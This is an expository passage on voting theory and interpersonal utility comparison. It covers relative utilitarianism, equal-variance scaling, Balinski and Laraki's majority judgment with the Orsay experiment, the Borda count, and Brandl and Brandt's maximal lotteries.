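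Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a society's goods. His key condition, stated in the title, is that giving everything to Ann is as bad as giving everything to Ben. Suppose having nothing is worth 0 to each of them, and having everything is worth M₁ to Ann and M₂ to Ben. If their utilities are added with weights w₁ and w₂, the two dictatorships have totals w₁M₁ and w₂M₂, which are equal only if the weights are proportional to 1/M₁ and 1/M₂. The condition is plausible for goods, because when Ann has everything Ben has nothing. It doesn't transfer well to elections, because Ann's favourite candidate may delight millions of other people while Ben's delights nobody else.

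### Options that change the scale

The best-known objection to relative utilitarianism is that the result depends on which options are on the list, as Arrow's example illustrates. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that the rule is generally sensitive to adding or removing options that are worse for everyone than some other option. In Arrow's example, B's party would have had a reason to fund C's campaign.

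Peitler and Schlag show that some options do not cause this problem. They call an option comparable if, for every person, some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good. The lottery may differ from person to person, so this category is broader than redundant options. For each person, a comparable option lies between that person's best and worst remaining options, so adding or removing it does not change anyone's scale. In the election above, for example, D is comparable to A and B. A has 1 point and B has 2 whether or not D is a candidate. Arrow's C is not comparable, because everyone would prefer any lottery between A and B to C.

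A second reply is that a choice between two options can sometimes reasonably depend on a third. Peitler and Schlag use an example from Sen, in which a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. Taking an apple is greedy only when it leaves none for anyone else. But the example doesn't explain why a hopeless candidate should affect a contest between A and B.

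Another solution is to fix the ends of each person's scale without looking at the list of candidates. Dhillon and Mertens assume that the options include the best and worst that each person could face, even if those aren't under discussion. Peitler and Schlag examine one rule that measures utilities against the current list and another that measures them against everything possible in the situation. The second rule isn't affected when a candidate joins or leaves the race, but it uses people's preferences about options that nobody can choose. Peitler and Schlag prove that any rule meeting their requirements of rationality, impartiality and respect for unanimous preferences must depend on the current list, on preferences about unavailable options, or both.

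Someone then has to decide which outcomes are possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related theory in which the planner chooses the relevant outcomes, because the planner could justify almost any decision by choosing the right ones. Their own examples have natural limits, such as the range of prices a shop might charge, but there is no such limit on who counts as a possible president. If some voters put 0 at the worst tyrant they can imagine, all the actual candidates may end up near the top of their scales, and those voters will have little influence, a problem that Hausman's formula shares.

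### Mild and desperate preferences

In a two-candidate race, relative utilitarianism is majority rule, since every voter with a preference gives one candidate 1 and the other 0. It therefore counts a mild preference as much as a desperate one. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two people who want the same item, which one values at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to award it to the first, but a rule that ignores the units has to treat them as if both valued it at $50. In the election over the dam, the same kind of rescaling gave people who would lose their homes no more influence than people who would not.

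Measuring utilities against a wider set of options can restore some of this information. In Pearce's example, four children would each get one extra toy under x, but a fifth would die. If x and y are the only options, x wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add four more options, in each of which one of the first four children dies instead. Death is now at the bottom of each of those children's scales, so the extra toy accounts for only a small part of the scale. The total for x is still about 4, but the total for y rises to nearly 5.

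Karni and Weymark defend equal weights by arguing that differences in people's capacity for well-being have no moral significance. On their view, someone who feels everything ten times as intensely has no claim to ten times the influence. But this does not answer the complaint about the dam, because the people in the valley may have the same capacity for well-being as everyone else and still have more to lose in this election. Giving everyone the same scale for their whole life would treat their capacities as equal, but when the scale covers only two candidates, it treats their stakes in the election as equal.

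Measuring stakes in money also raises questions of fairness. Peitler and Schlag describe a company that charges students $20 and adults $35 for the same product. If the government bans student discounts, the company will charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, will then fall from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rise from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults, so the total will increase.

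Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's surplus by the most it could get if the product were sold at cost. The ban then lowers the students' result from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, the discounts are the better policy on this scale. Measuring surplus in money gives more influence to people who would pay more, and rescaling removes that advantage. But rescaling does not distinguish between people who would pay more because they are richer and those who would because they need the product more.

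### The spread of a voter's scores

People who accept that voters should have equal influence must still decide what to equalise. Relative utilitarianism equalises the difference in utility between each voter's best and worst candidates. But suppose that, in an election with ten candidates, Ann gives one candidate 1 and the other nine 0, while Ben gives five candidates 1 and the other five 0. Both use the full range, but Ann's ballot affects 9 of the 45 possible contests between two candidates, while Ben's affects 25.

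The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 for equalising the variance of voters' scores instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a voter's scores from their mean. Dividing each voter's scores by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives every voter the same variance. Cotton-Barratt and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended this method together. MacAskill applied it to people who are unsure which moral theory is true, treating each theory as a voter with its own scale.

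One argument for giving every voter's scores the same variance is geometric. With three candidates, a voter's scores are a point in three-dimensional space. Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't affect the result, so we subtract the voter's mean from each. This puts a voter who likes all the candidates equally at zero. Any other voter's distance from zero is √3 times the standard deviation of their scores, or √m times with m candidates. Equal variance therefore puts all voters with a preference at the same distance from indifference.

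Dividing by the standard deviation also gives Ann and Ben the same average squared gap between two randomly chosen candidates. Ann's standard deviation is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.5, so after the division Ann has 9 gaps of about 3.33 and Ben has 25 gaps of 2. Ann therefore affects fewer contests between two candidates than Ben does, but has more influence on each. The squared gaps add up to 100 for each voter.

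This can change the winner. For example, in one election eleven voters give A a score of 1 and both B and C a score of 0, and ten voters give A 0, B 1 and C 0.5.

| Candidate | Each of the 11 | Each of the 10 | Plain total | Total with equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 11 | 23.3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 12.2 |

Suppose eleven voters score A at 1 and both B and C at 0, while ten score B at 1, C at 1/2 and A at 0. Everyone has used the full range, so relative utilitarianism keeps the plain totals and elects A. Dividing each voter's scores by their standard deviation elects B instead. The standard deviation is about 0.471 for each of the eleven and about 0.408 for each of the ten, so A's total becomes 11/0.471, or about 23.3, and B's becomes 10/0.408, or about 24.5. Each of the ten now counts as much as 1.15 of the eleven in the contest between A and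 B, because the ten think C is mediocre while the majority thinks C is as bad as B.

The result depends on squaring the gaps. The eleven voters' gaps between pairs of candidates are 1, 1 and 0, and the ten voters' gaps are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets average 2/3. If equal influence means the same average gap, all 21 voters already have equal influence and A should win.

Equal variance also depends on the list of candidates in a way that relative utilitarianism does not. Suppose a new candidate joins the race, and every voter gives the newcomer the same score as B. The equal-variance totals become about 25.4 for A and 24.1 for B, so A wins again. The newcomer is comparable in Peitler and Schlag's sense and does not change the 0-to-1 totals, which stay at 11 and 10.

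We could reduce the effect of minor candidates by giving them less weight when calculating the variance, perhaps in proportion to their chance of winning. In the original election with 21 voters, if A and B have equal weights, A wins when C's weight is below about 21%, and B wins when it is higher. An official forecast of C's chances could then decide the contest between A and B.

Giving every voter's scores equal variance could discourage exaggeration, because moving middling scores to the ends of the scale usually increases a voter's variance and so reduces the weight of each point. But the argument that this would make voters score honestly assumes that they all agree on each candidate's chance of winning, which supporters of rival parties rarely do. Honest scores are also only a means to electing good candidates. A simple 0-to-1 scale might produce better results even if many voters gave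 only 0s and 1s, because it would then work like approval voting.

When there are two candidates, scaling every voter's utilities to have the same range, the same variance or the same average gap produces majority rule, so "one person, one vote" is enough to determine what equal influence means. With three candidates it isn't enough, because the three methods can give the same voter different amounts of influence over the contest between A and B, even though each method treats all voters alike. The principle that citizens deserve an equal say rules out counting one person's ballot twice, but it doesn't determine whether A or B should win in the 21-voter example above.

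## The case for shared verbal grades

Range, variance and average gap give different answers because each converts one voter's numbers into another's in a different way. Balinski and Laraki avoid this conversion with majority judgment. Voters use familiar words to say how good each candidate would be in office, rather than how strongly they prefer one candidate to another, and officials count those words without adjusting them.

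Balinski and Laraki write that a grade has "strictly nothing to do with a utility". A judge who dislikes a wine may still grade it highly for its merits. *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) gives a political example from France in 2002. Many left-wing voters would have hated to see the conservative Jacques Chirac beat the Socialist Lionel Jospin, but they were delighted when he beat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen by a wide margin. Their satisfaction with a Chirac victory depended on who lost, even though they could have rated him "Acceptable" as a president throughout.

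Shared verbal grades require voters to agree on what each grade means, which is easier than Robbins's problem of comparing two people's satisfaction. People can learn to apply a word to the same standard, as diving judges do. However, the winner may not be the utilitarian winner, because voters are no longer reporting what they stand to gain.

### The middle grade

More than half the voters think a candidate deserves at least their median grade, and more than half think the candidate deserves at most that grade. With an even number of voters, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median. The scientist Francis Galton recommended the median in 1907 for juries setting damages, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low, and an average would give cranks more influence the more extreme their figures were.

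If two candidates have the same median, officials remove one copy of that grade from each list and compare the medians of what remains, repeating this until the medians differ. Suppose X has Very Good, Good and Poor, while Y has Good, Good and Acceptable. Both medians are Good, so officials remove one Good from each, leaving X with Very Good and Poor, and Y with Good and Acceptable. When two grades remain, the lower one counts as the median, so Y wins with Acceptable against X's Poor. Two candidates tie only if their lists of grades are identical.

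Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, describes a shortcut for ranking two candidates with the same median grade in a large electorate. For each candidate, officials calculate the share of voters who graded the candidate above the median and the share who graded the candidate below it. The candidate with the largest of these four shares ranks ahead of the other if those voters graded the candidate above the median, and behind if they graded the candidate below it.

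Laraki uses an example with two candidates to argue that grades can correct majority rule.

| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

Sixty per cent of voters prefer B to A. Yet A has more Excellents, by 40% to 36%, and fewer Inadequates, by 24% to 30%. Both candidates have a median grade of Acceptable, so majority judgment compares the shares of voters who graded each candidate above or below Acceptable. The largest of these four shares is the 40% who graded A above it, so A wins. Laraki calls B's victory under majority rule a "domination paradox", but it is a paradox only if one voter's Excellent is worth as much as another's.

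Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, presents the method as a possible answer to the old complaint that a lukewarm majority can override a passionate minority. It works in Laraki's example, but the election over the dam could go the other way. Suppose the 400,000 people in the valley grade A Excellent and B "to Reject", while the other 600,000 grade B Good and A Acceptable. B wins with a median of Good to A's Acceptable. The valley gave B the lowest possible grade, but a milder one would have produced the same result.

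### Changing the labels

Some people have suggested simplifying majority judgment by giving 5 points for Excellent, 4 for Very Good and so on down to 0, then adding up the points. Balinski and Laraki ask why the numbers should not be 10, 7, 6, 3, 1 and −2 instead. The choice of numbers can change who wins, even with only three voters.

| | Grades | Total with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | Total with 10, 7, 6, 3, 1, −2 | Median |
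|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very Good, Very Good, Acceptable | 10 | 17 | Very Good |
| B | Good, Good, Good | 9 | 18 | Good |

A has the higher total on one set of numbers and B on the other, but A has the higher median on both. If φ is any relabelling that keeps the grades in order, and r₁ to rₙ are the grades from an odd number of voters, then

median(φ(r₁), …, φ(rₙ)) = φ(median(r₁, …, rₙ)),

because the same voter stays in the middle. An average is sure to pass this test only if φ has the form ar + b, which keeps equal steps equal. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among methods without sudden jumps, the only ones that pass for every φ are those that pick out a fixed place in the order, such as the highest grade, the third highest or the lowest. Galton's argument about majorities is one reason to choose the middle.

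The proof requires the relabelling φ to be the same for every voter. If each voter's grades could be relabelled differently, no method of this kind would give consistent results. Balinski and Laraki present this as a form of Arrow's theorem. Formally, then, the median requires level comparability, applied to grades instead of utilities.

### Numbers or words

Balinski and Laraki's case against numerical ballots draws on measurement theory, which studies what we can infer from numbers assigned to things. Averages make sense on an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal differences in what is being measured. The points on a ballot usually have no definition, so one voter may consider 80 out of 100 excellent and another middling.

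Even a familiar scale may have uneven steps. French schools mark out of 20, but an 18 is unheard of in philosophy, so Balinski and Laraki deny that an extra point means the same near the top as in the middle. They think Danish schools have corrected for this. The passing marks there are 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12, and they should go to 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of passing students, respectively. Each percentage matches the share of the range from 2 to 12 that lies nearest to that mark. Election officials could not copy this, because they would have to announce the points before knowing how often voters would use them. The right points would also change whenever a candidate withdrew.

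Smith (2013), in *"Measurement theory" and its mis-application to attack Range Voting*, replies that the rarity of 18s in teachers' grading is irrelevant to whether the scale is an interval scale. That seems right, since 18s could be rare simply because few essays are that good. Smith also argues that the standard list of scale types is incomplete. Probabilities, unlike an interval scale, have fixed limits of 0 and 1, but we can still average them. If one procedure succeeds 20% of the time and another 60%, choosing between them by coin toss succeeds 40% of the time. Smith calls this type a range scale and says that scores work the same way, since two scores of 50 have the same effect as one 0 and one 100.

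They do have the same effect on the total, but that follows from the counting rule and doesn't show that two voters who find a candidate mediocre express the same collective opinion as one admirer and one enemy. Smith can accept this, because he holds that "voting is an exercise of power, not a sentiment" and that only the counting rule gives a vote its meaning. His defence of adding scores is consistent, but like the argument from equal influence, it doesn't show that the winner is the candidate voters value most.

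Smith is more persuasive when he argues that words are no clearer than numbers. He could not tell from his French dictionaries that "assez bien" is a better grade than "passable". In a 1968 study he cites, students rated the phrase "slightly poor" 8.48 on average and housewives rated it 5.92, although he admits to picking one of the largest differences. He also doubts that verbal grades stay fixed when the candidates change. A voter who grades Royal Excellent, Bayrou Poor and Sarkozy "to Reject" might well move Bayrou up to Excellent if Royal withdrew. The median and the total are both independent of irrelevant alternatives only as long as voters don't change their grades in this way.

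Smith also objects that an honest ballot can backfire. In a case Balinski discusses, nine people grade two restaurants, and A wins with a median of Fairly Good to B's Acceptable. Two latecomers then grade A Excellent and B Very Good. A's median stays at Fairly Good, but B's rises to Good, so B wins because two people who preferred A turned up. This can't happen when scores are added. Balinski answers that this reversal requires a jump in B's grades exactly at the middle, which is practically impossible with many voters.

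### The Orsay experiment

Balinski and Laraki tested their method on 22 April 2007, during the first round of the French presidential election, in three of the twelve voting precincts of Orsay, a suburb of Paris. After casting their official votes, people could enter a booth and fill in a second ballot that asked them to judge "in conscience" what kind of president each of the twelve candidates would be. The six grades were Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and "to Reject". In French, all but the last were familiar school grades. A blank counted as "to Reject".

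Of the 2,360 people who voted officially, 1,752 (74%) took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid. Most voters needed about a minute. One in three gave their highest grade to more than one candidate, and only 52% gave any candidate an Excellent.

| Candidate | Official vote in the three precincts | Median grade | Voters grading higher | Voters grading lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Bayrou (centrist) | 25.5% | Good | 44.3% | 30.6% |
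| Ségolène Royal (Socialist) | 29.9% | Good | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (conservative) | 29.0% | Good | 38.9% | 46.9% |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 5.9% | to Reject | 25.7% | none |

Bayrou moved from third place to first. Le Pen fell from fourth to last, because 74.4% of voters rejected him. The method did not automatically favour the centrist. Royal came first in one of the three precincts, although the ballots there implied that Bayrou would have beaten her head to head by 53.5% to 46.5%. Orsay was not typical of France, where Sarkozy led the first round, so we cannot infer from these results who would have won nationally.

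The experiment showed that ordinary voters can grade a dozen candidates quickly and willingly. Laraki reports that about 400,000 people used the method in a left-wing primary in January 2022. It is harder to determine whether voters meant the same thing by each word. Balinski and Laraki offer three main tests of this.

Balinski and Laraki compared how often voters in each precinct used each grade. The average ballot had 0.7 Excellents in all three precincts, and between 4.3 and 4.8 rejections. But each precinct could contain the same mixture of strict and lenient voters, so these similar averages do not show that individual voters meant the same thing by a grade. When Balinski and Laraki tested approval voting in 2002, voters approved about the same number of candidates in every precinct, and the two researchers warned that this did not prove that an approval had a common, absolute meaning.

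They also drew random samples of 50 and 100 ballots and again found similar averages. This adds very little, because random samples from one set of ballots tend to resemble one another whatever the voters meant by their grades.

Finally, they used the grades to estimate the run-off between Royal and Sarkozy in the three precincts. The estimate gave Royal 52.3%, and she got 51.3%. This is good evidence that people graded sincerely. But the estimate depends only on which of the two candidates each voter graded higher, so it would have been just as accurate if every voter had used a private standard for "Good".

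Balinski later conceded that nobody can show that voters attach exactly the same meaning to a grade. He called the evidence circumstantial, and added that a voter might hesitate between neighbouring grades but not between Fairly Good and Poor. That is plausible for a single voter, but it doesn't rule out two voters whose standards differ by a whole grade.

### Strict and lenient voters

In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau examines what happens when graders' standards differ. Jack and Jill each take two tests. Mr Easy gives a B for 60%, while Ms Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65%. Jack gets 63% from Easy and 88% from Measly, so he earns two Bs. Jill gets 89% from Easy and 64% from Measly, so she earns a B and a D. Jack looks clearly better from the grades, but Jill's average score is a point higher.

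Changes in voters' grading standards can reverse the result of an election. Suppose three voters have opinions of candidates A and B, measurable on a scale from 0 to 100. At first, every voter requires 60 to grade a candidate Good and 40 for Fair. Then voter 1 becomes stricter, requiring 80 for Good and 60 for Fair, and voter 2 becomes more lenient, requiring 50 and 30.

| | Opinion of A | Opinion of B | Grades for A and B, same standards | Grades for A and B, different standards |
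|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 65 | 45 | Good, Fair | Fair, Poor |
| Voter 2 | 70 | 55 | Good, Fair | Good, Good |
| Voter 3 | 30 | 60 | Poor, Good | Poor, Good |
| Median | 65 | 55 | Good, Fair | Fair, Good |

A wins if voters grade by the same standards and B wins if they grade by different ones, although nobody has changed their mind about either candidate. An official who saw only the final grades could not tell that voters had used different standards.

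If we know nothing about the thresholds between grades, Voter 1's opinions of 65 and 45 could produce Good and Fair, Fair and Poor, or any other pair of grades that puts A higher. We can therefore learn only how each voter orders the candidates from the grades, which is the information Arrow allowed. Suppose we would rank any two candidates by the voters' exact opinions of those two alone if we had them. Morreau calls a grading rule sound if its ranking matches that one whatever opinions lie behind the grades. He proves that when the thresholds are completely unknown and there are three or more candidates, no sound rule can meet the rest of Arrow's conditions, including the ban on dictators.

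Balinski and Laraki agree that grades are useless without a common language. They expect campaigns and media coverage to teach voters what the words mean, but Morreau doubts it. Expert panels discuss hard cases and hold calibration meetings, but no government could require voters to do the same. Officials also couldn't correct for differences in strictness afterwards, since changing someone's Excellent to a Good would be tampering. When two voters grade a candidate differently, it is also hard to tell whether they disagree about the candidate or about what the grades mean.

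But complete ignorance about thresholds is an extreme assumption. People who speak the same language and went to similar schools will not use "Excellent" in just any way. Morreau suggests that differences might cancel out in a large electorate if thresholds cluster around a norm. *Democracy without Enlightenment* (Morreau 2020) identifies conditions on people's competence under which median grades are likely to be right.

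A large electorate would not be enough unless strictness were also unrelated to opinion. If each of the three voters stood for a million people, B would still win, even though there would be as many strict voters as lenient ones. Suppose instead that each group of a million were half strict and half lenient, by the standards of voters 1 and 2. Both candidates would then have a median of Fair and receive Good from a third of all voters, but only a sixth would grade A Poor, compared with a third for B, so A would win again. As with voters' stakes in the dam election, the danger is a difference between groups. A survey would have to look for such a difference by asking supporters of different parties to grade the same imaginary candidates.

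### Shared thresholds and shared gaps

Majority judgment uses only the order of the grades. It therefore needs less comparability than range voting, but only in the spacing between grades, which affects a total but not a median.

But differences in how harshly voters grade can change which candidate has the higher median without changing the margin between their totals. Suppose Excellent is worth 3 points, Good 2, Fair 1 and Poor 0. When the voters in the example above use the same standards, A and B each have 4 points. If voter 1 instead marks both candidates down by one grade, to Fair and Poor, and voter 2 marks both up by one, to Excellent and Good, the totals are still 4 each, because a voter who is equally harsh or lenient towards everyone doesn't change the margin between candidates. The medians, which favoured A by Good to Fair, now favour B by Good to Fair.

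Majority judgment therefore requires voters to draw the lines between grades in roughly the same places, but the grades can be any distance apart. Range voting instead requires a point to mean the same amount to every voter, though voters can have different zero points. Neither requirement implies the other, just as unit comparability and level comparability of utilities don't imply each other.

In practice, voters also don't need to share every threshold, because only the ones next to the median matter. At Orsay, the three leading candidates all had a median of Good. Disagreement about where Very Good ends and Excellent begins could not have affected their order, since both grades counted simply as higher than Good. The thresholds on either side of Good did matter. Royal finished ahead of Sarkozy because 41.5% of voters graded her below Good, compared with 46.9% for him. Modest differences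 in strictness between left-wing and right-wing voters could have closed that gap.

Laraki answers that every kind of ballot has this problem. Two voters may rank the same candidate first even though one considers the candidate excellent and the other only the least bad option, and two grades of Excellent surely have more in common than two first-place rankings. But a strict voter and a lenient voter who both prefer A to B will at least rank them the same way.

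## Whether counting rankings also compares voters

Voters who prefer A to B cast the same ranking whether their preference is strong or mild, and their rankings are counted without regard to who has more to gain. In defending ordinal methods, Felsenthal argues that ignoring this difference avoids interpersonal comparisons. Other writers think that counting rankings still compares voters and only makes the comparisons harder to see.

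### Gainers and losers

Hildreth (1953) argued in *Alternative conditions for social orderings* that even majority rule compares people. In a passage that Lehtinen quotes, he describes majority rule as a head count that sets everyone who would be better off under B than under A against everyone who would be worse off. Hildreth concluded that we can choose which interpersonal comparisons to make, but cannot avoid making them.

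In the earlier three-voter election, majority rule elects B because two voters gain and one loses, however large the gains and the loss are. An official can declare B the winner without believing anything about how much each voter stands to gain or lose.

Someone who says that B's victory is better for the voters as a group must believe that the two gains outweigh the one loss, which is true only if the gains are, on average, more than half as large as the loss. Hildreth's argument therefore applies to people who defend majority rule by its effect on welfare. It has less force against those who think B should win simply because more citizens want B and each deserves an equal say.

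### Places in a ranking

The Borda count goes beyond counting heads. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| | Points from each of the three | Points from each of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three of five voters prefer A to B, but B wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. Each of the three ranks A one place above B, while each of the other two ranks B two places above A. The count gives each minority voter's preference twice the weight, so these preferences add up to 4 points for B against the majority's 3 for A.

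Let g be what each of the three would gain from having A rather than B, and h what each of the two would lose. The doubling gives the right answer for a utilitarian if 2h is greater than 3g, or h is more than 1.5 times g, because B is then the utilitarian winner. The Borda count gives the result we would get if h were twice g, and majority rule the result we would get if they were equal. We can't tell the true ratio from the rankings, because the two voters might see hardly any difference between the candidates and still write B, C, A, while the other three might be desperate for A to win.

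The doubling comes from C's position. If the two voters move C to the bottom and rank the candidates B, A, C, then A wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B. The mathematician Donald Saari, who defends the Borda count, reported in 1998 that readers of his drafts disagreed about whether the method had anything to do with interpersonal comparisons.

### What replaces comparisons of welfare

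On Baccelli's analysis, both groups of readers are partly right. It starts from a belief common in the 1970s that is false if taken literally, namely that a society can avoid Arrow's dictator only by comparing people's welfare. The Borda count works with ordinal, non-comparable utilities, because replacing a voter's utilities with any others in the same order leaves the same number of candidates below each one, and so the same Borda points. It always produces a transitive ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It fails only one of Arrow's conditions, independence. Relative utilitarianism satisfies and fails the same conditions with cardinal, non-comparable utilities, which Sen's version of the theorem covers.

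Relative utilitarianism uses ratios between gaps in each person's utilities, which are the same in any units, as in the election with candidate D. This requires measuring each person's utilities precisely, but it doesn't require assuming that utilities are comparable between people. Baccelli concludes more generally that the more exactly utilities are measured within each person, the less room there is for non-comparability between people. In the extreme case, where each person's utility could be written in only one way, every number would be comparable with every other.

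An ordering contains no ratios of this kind, but it does give each candidate a place. If B is two places above A on a ballot, any order-preserving change to the voter's utility numbers leaves that gap the same. Baccelli classes the gap as "other personal data" rather than a fact about welfare, since two places could represent any amount of welfare. The Borda count compares voters by the places they give candidates, without comparing how well off the voters are.

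Independence would prevent both rules from using this information, because two options alone don't determine a share of a voter's range or a count of places. Baccelli works out how much of independence each rule can keep. The Borda ranking of A and B stays the same as long as each voter has the same utilities for A and B and ranks the same number of candidates between the two, whoever those candidates are. Under relative utilitarianism, the ranking of A and B stays the same as long as each voter has the same utilities for A and B and the same utility difference between their best and worst options. Both rules therefore use the supposedly irrelevant options to compare one voter with another.

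The Borda count even needs something like unit comparability. Doubling the gap between two candidates from one place to two on every ballot would not change their order in the result, but doubling it on only some ballots might, as the election with five voters illustrates. Utilitarianism treats gains in utility in the same way.

Baccelli therefore revises the old claim instead of rejecting it. In the revised version, Arrow's theorem shows that a rule satisfying the remaining conditions must compare either people's welfare or some other information about them. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had considered a similar claim in 2004 and found it not very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. But a dictatorship, which Arrow's conditions already forbid, distinguishes people only by name. Baccelli also adds that people who give up independence and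 people who give up non-comparability do so for the same purpose, which the usual account of that choice leaves out.

### When zero has a meaning

Baccelli also shows that a society can keep both independence and non-comparability if utilities have a natural zero, as weights and lengths do. Each person's utility u can then be rescaled to au but not shifted to au + b. If all utilities are above zero, society can rank options by multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them.

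| | Option x | Option y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 12 | 8 |
| Product | 20 | 15 |
| Sum, with Ben's numbers multiplied by 100 | 210 | 305 |
| Product, with Ben's numbers multiplied by 100 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Changing Ben's unit reverses the order of the sums but not the order of the products. Moving from y to x doubles Ann's utility and reduces Ben's by a third, and these proportions are the same in any units. The product rule has no dictator and uses no third option. Sen's argument doesn't apply to it, because that argument requires changing both the zero and the unit of a scale to make two numbers match, and here only the unit can change. The rule still compares people by their proportional gains and losses.

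The rule is of little use in elections. Choices between lotteries don't supply a natural zero, and a voter may think some candidates worse than leaving the office empty, which would give those candidates negative utilities. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a short proof of Tsui and Weymark's 1997 theorem that, if utilities can be positive, zero or negative, a ranking that doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility must follow a single person, provided that it has no sudden jumps and favours whatever is better for everybody.

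The key step in the proof compares other outcomes with one that gives both Ann and Ben 0. Changing either person's unit leaves the zeros unchanged, so society must rank an outcome with 3 for Ann and −1 for Ben against the zero outcome in the same way as one with 0.003 for Ann and −1,000 for Ben. If society accepts one such trade, in which Ann gains and Ben loses, it has to accept them all, however small her gain and large his loss.

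Society could try to avoid this by ranking every such mixed outcome below zero, whoever gains. It would then also have to rank a loss for one person alone below zero, because some mixed outcomes are better for both people than that loss. Suppose Ben alone loses 1. If the ranking has no sudden jumps, some small loss for Ann alone is less bad than this, and some even smaller loss for Ben alone is less bad than Ann's. But we can change Ben's unit so that his loss of 1 becomes that smaller number. By the first judgement, Ann's loss is then less bad than Ben's smaller loss, which contradicts the second judgement.

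Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, again arrives at dictatorship when each person's welfare is measured as length is, by joining amounts together, and different people's scales can't be compared. With full comparability, the same approach leads to classical utilitarianism.

### Majority margins and lotteries

Pairwise majority falls outside Baccelli's scheme, which covers only rules that always produce a transitive ranking. It considers two candidates at a time and uses only each voter's order, so by Baccelli's criteria it compares neither welfare nor places. The drawback of this approach is that it can produce Condorcet cycles.

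Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, let society choose a lottery over the candidates and drop the requirement that preferences be transitive. Preferences must still be continuous and convex. Roughly, continuity means that small changes to a lottery don't reverse a strict preference, and convexity means that if two lotteries are both better than a third, so is any mixture of them. These two conditions guarantee that some lottery is at least as good as every other, even when preferences cycle. Brandl and Brandt add a technical symmetry condition, then ask which rules respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence and treat all voters alike.

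They prove that, with at least four candidates and a wide enough variety of possible preferences, such a rule can exist only if strength of preference plays no part in how voters judge lotteries. When one candidate is drawn from each of two lotteries, a voter must prefer the lottery that is more likely to produce the better candidate, no matter how much better. Someone who ranks the candidates A, B, C must therefore be indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, because the coin is as likely to produce someone better than B as someone worse. No such rule could allow for preferences like those of the traveller who put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, because a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff is worth only a half on that scale and the traveller would not be indifferent.

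Independence is the main reason, as in Sen's theorem. Only lotteries that include a third candidate could reveal how strongly someone prefers A to B, and under independence society may not use those lotteries to decide between A and B.

With at least five candidates, only one rule remains. For each pair of candidates, it scores each voter 1 for preferring the first, −1 for preferring the second and 0 for indifference. The sum of these scores is the majority margin. Society prefers one lottery to another if a randomly chosen voter is more likely to prefer the candidate drawn from the first lottery to the candidate drawn from the second than the other way around.

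A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats by this standard. If one candidate beats all the others by majority, that candidate wins for certain. In the election with five voters, A beats both B and C by three to two, so A wins, whereas the Borda count elects B. In Condorcet's cycle of three voters, each candidate gets a probability of 1/3.

Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and four proposals for a national budget.

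| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins are 40, 10 and 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each, C 2/3 and D zero. Each of the first three gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's large win over B helps C. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can blend the proposals in these proportions. That would give 25% of the budget to education, about 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and about 18.3% to the military.

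The margin of 40 reflects how many delegates prefer A to B, not how strongly they prefer it. Brandl and Brandt point out that their rule must allow for strength in society's preferences but exclude it from individuals' preferences. They call the rule "pairwise utilitarianism", but acknowledge that it is no more utilitarian than approval voting or the Borda count. A method that adds numbers across voters therefore does not necessarily compare their welfare.

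They also consider what happens if everyone's preferences, and society's, obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A rule can then satisfy the other requirements only if each voter sorts the candidates into at most two groups and is indifferent within each. With at least four candidates, the only such rule is approval voting. A cardinal method can thus satisfy Arrow's conditions, but only when voters have no differences in strength of preference to report.

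Giving up transitivity allows a voter's preferences to form a cycle. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D from best to worst and judges lotteries in the way the theorem requires. The first lottery gives A a 2/5 chance and D a 3/5 chance, and the second gives B a 3/5 chance and D a 2/5 chance. The voter prefers C for certain to the first lottery, the first lottery to the second, and the second to C for certain. A trader could seemingly take money from this voter by charging for each swap around the cycle. Brandl and Brandt reply that this works only if the trader doesn't offer mixtures of the three options, because a voter who could choose any mixture would pick a favourite and refuse to trade it.

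### Ballots and judgements about the result

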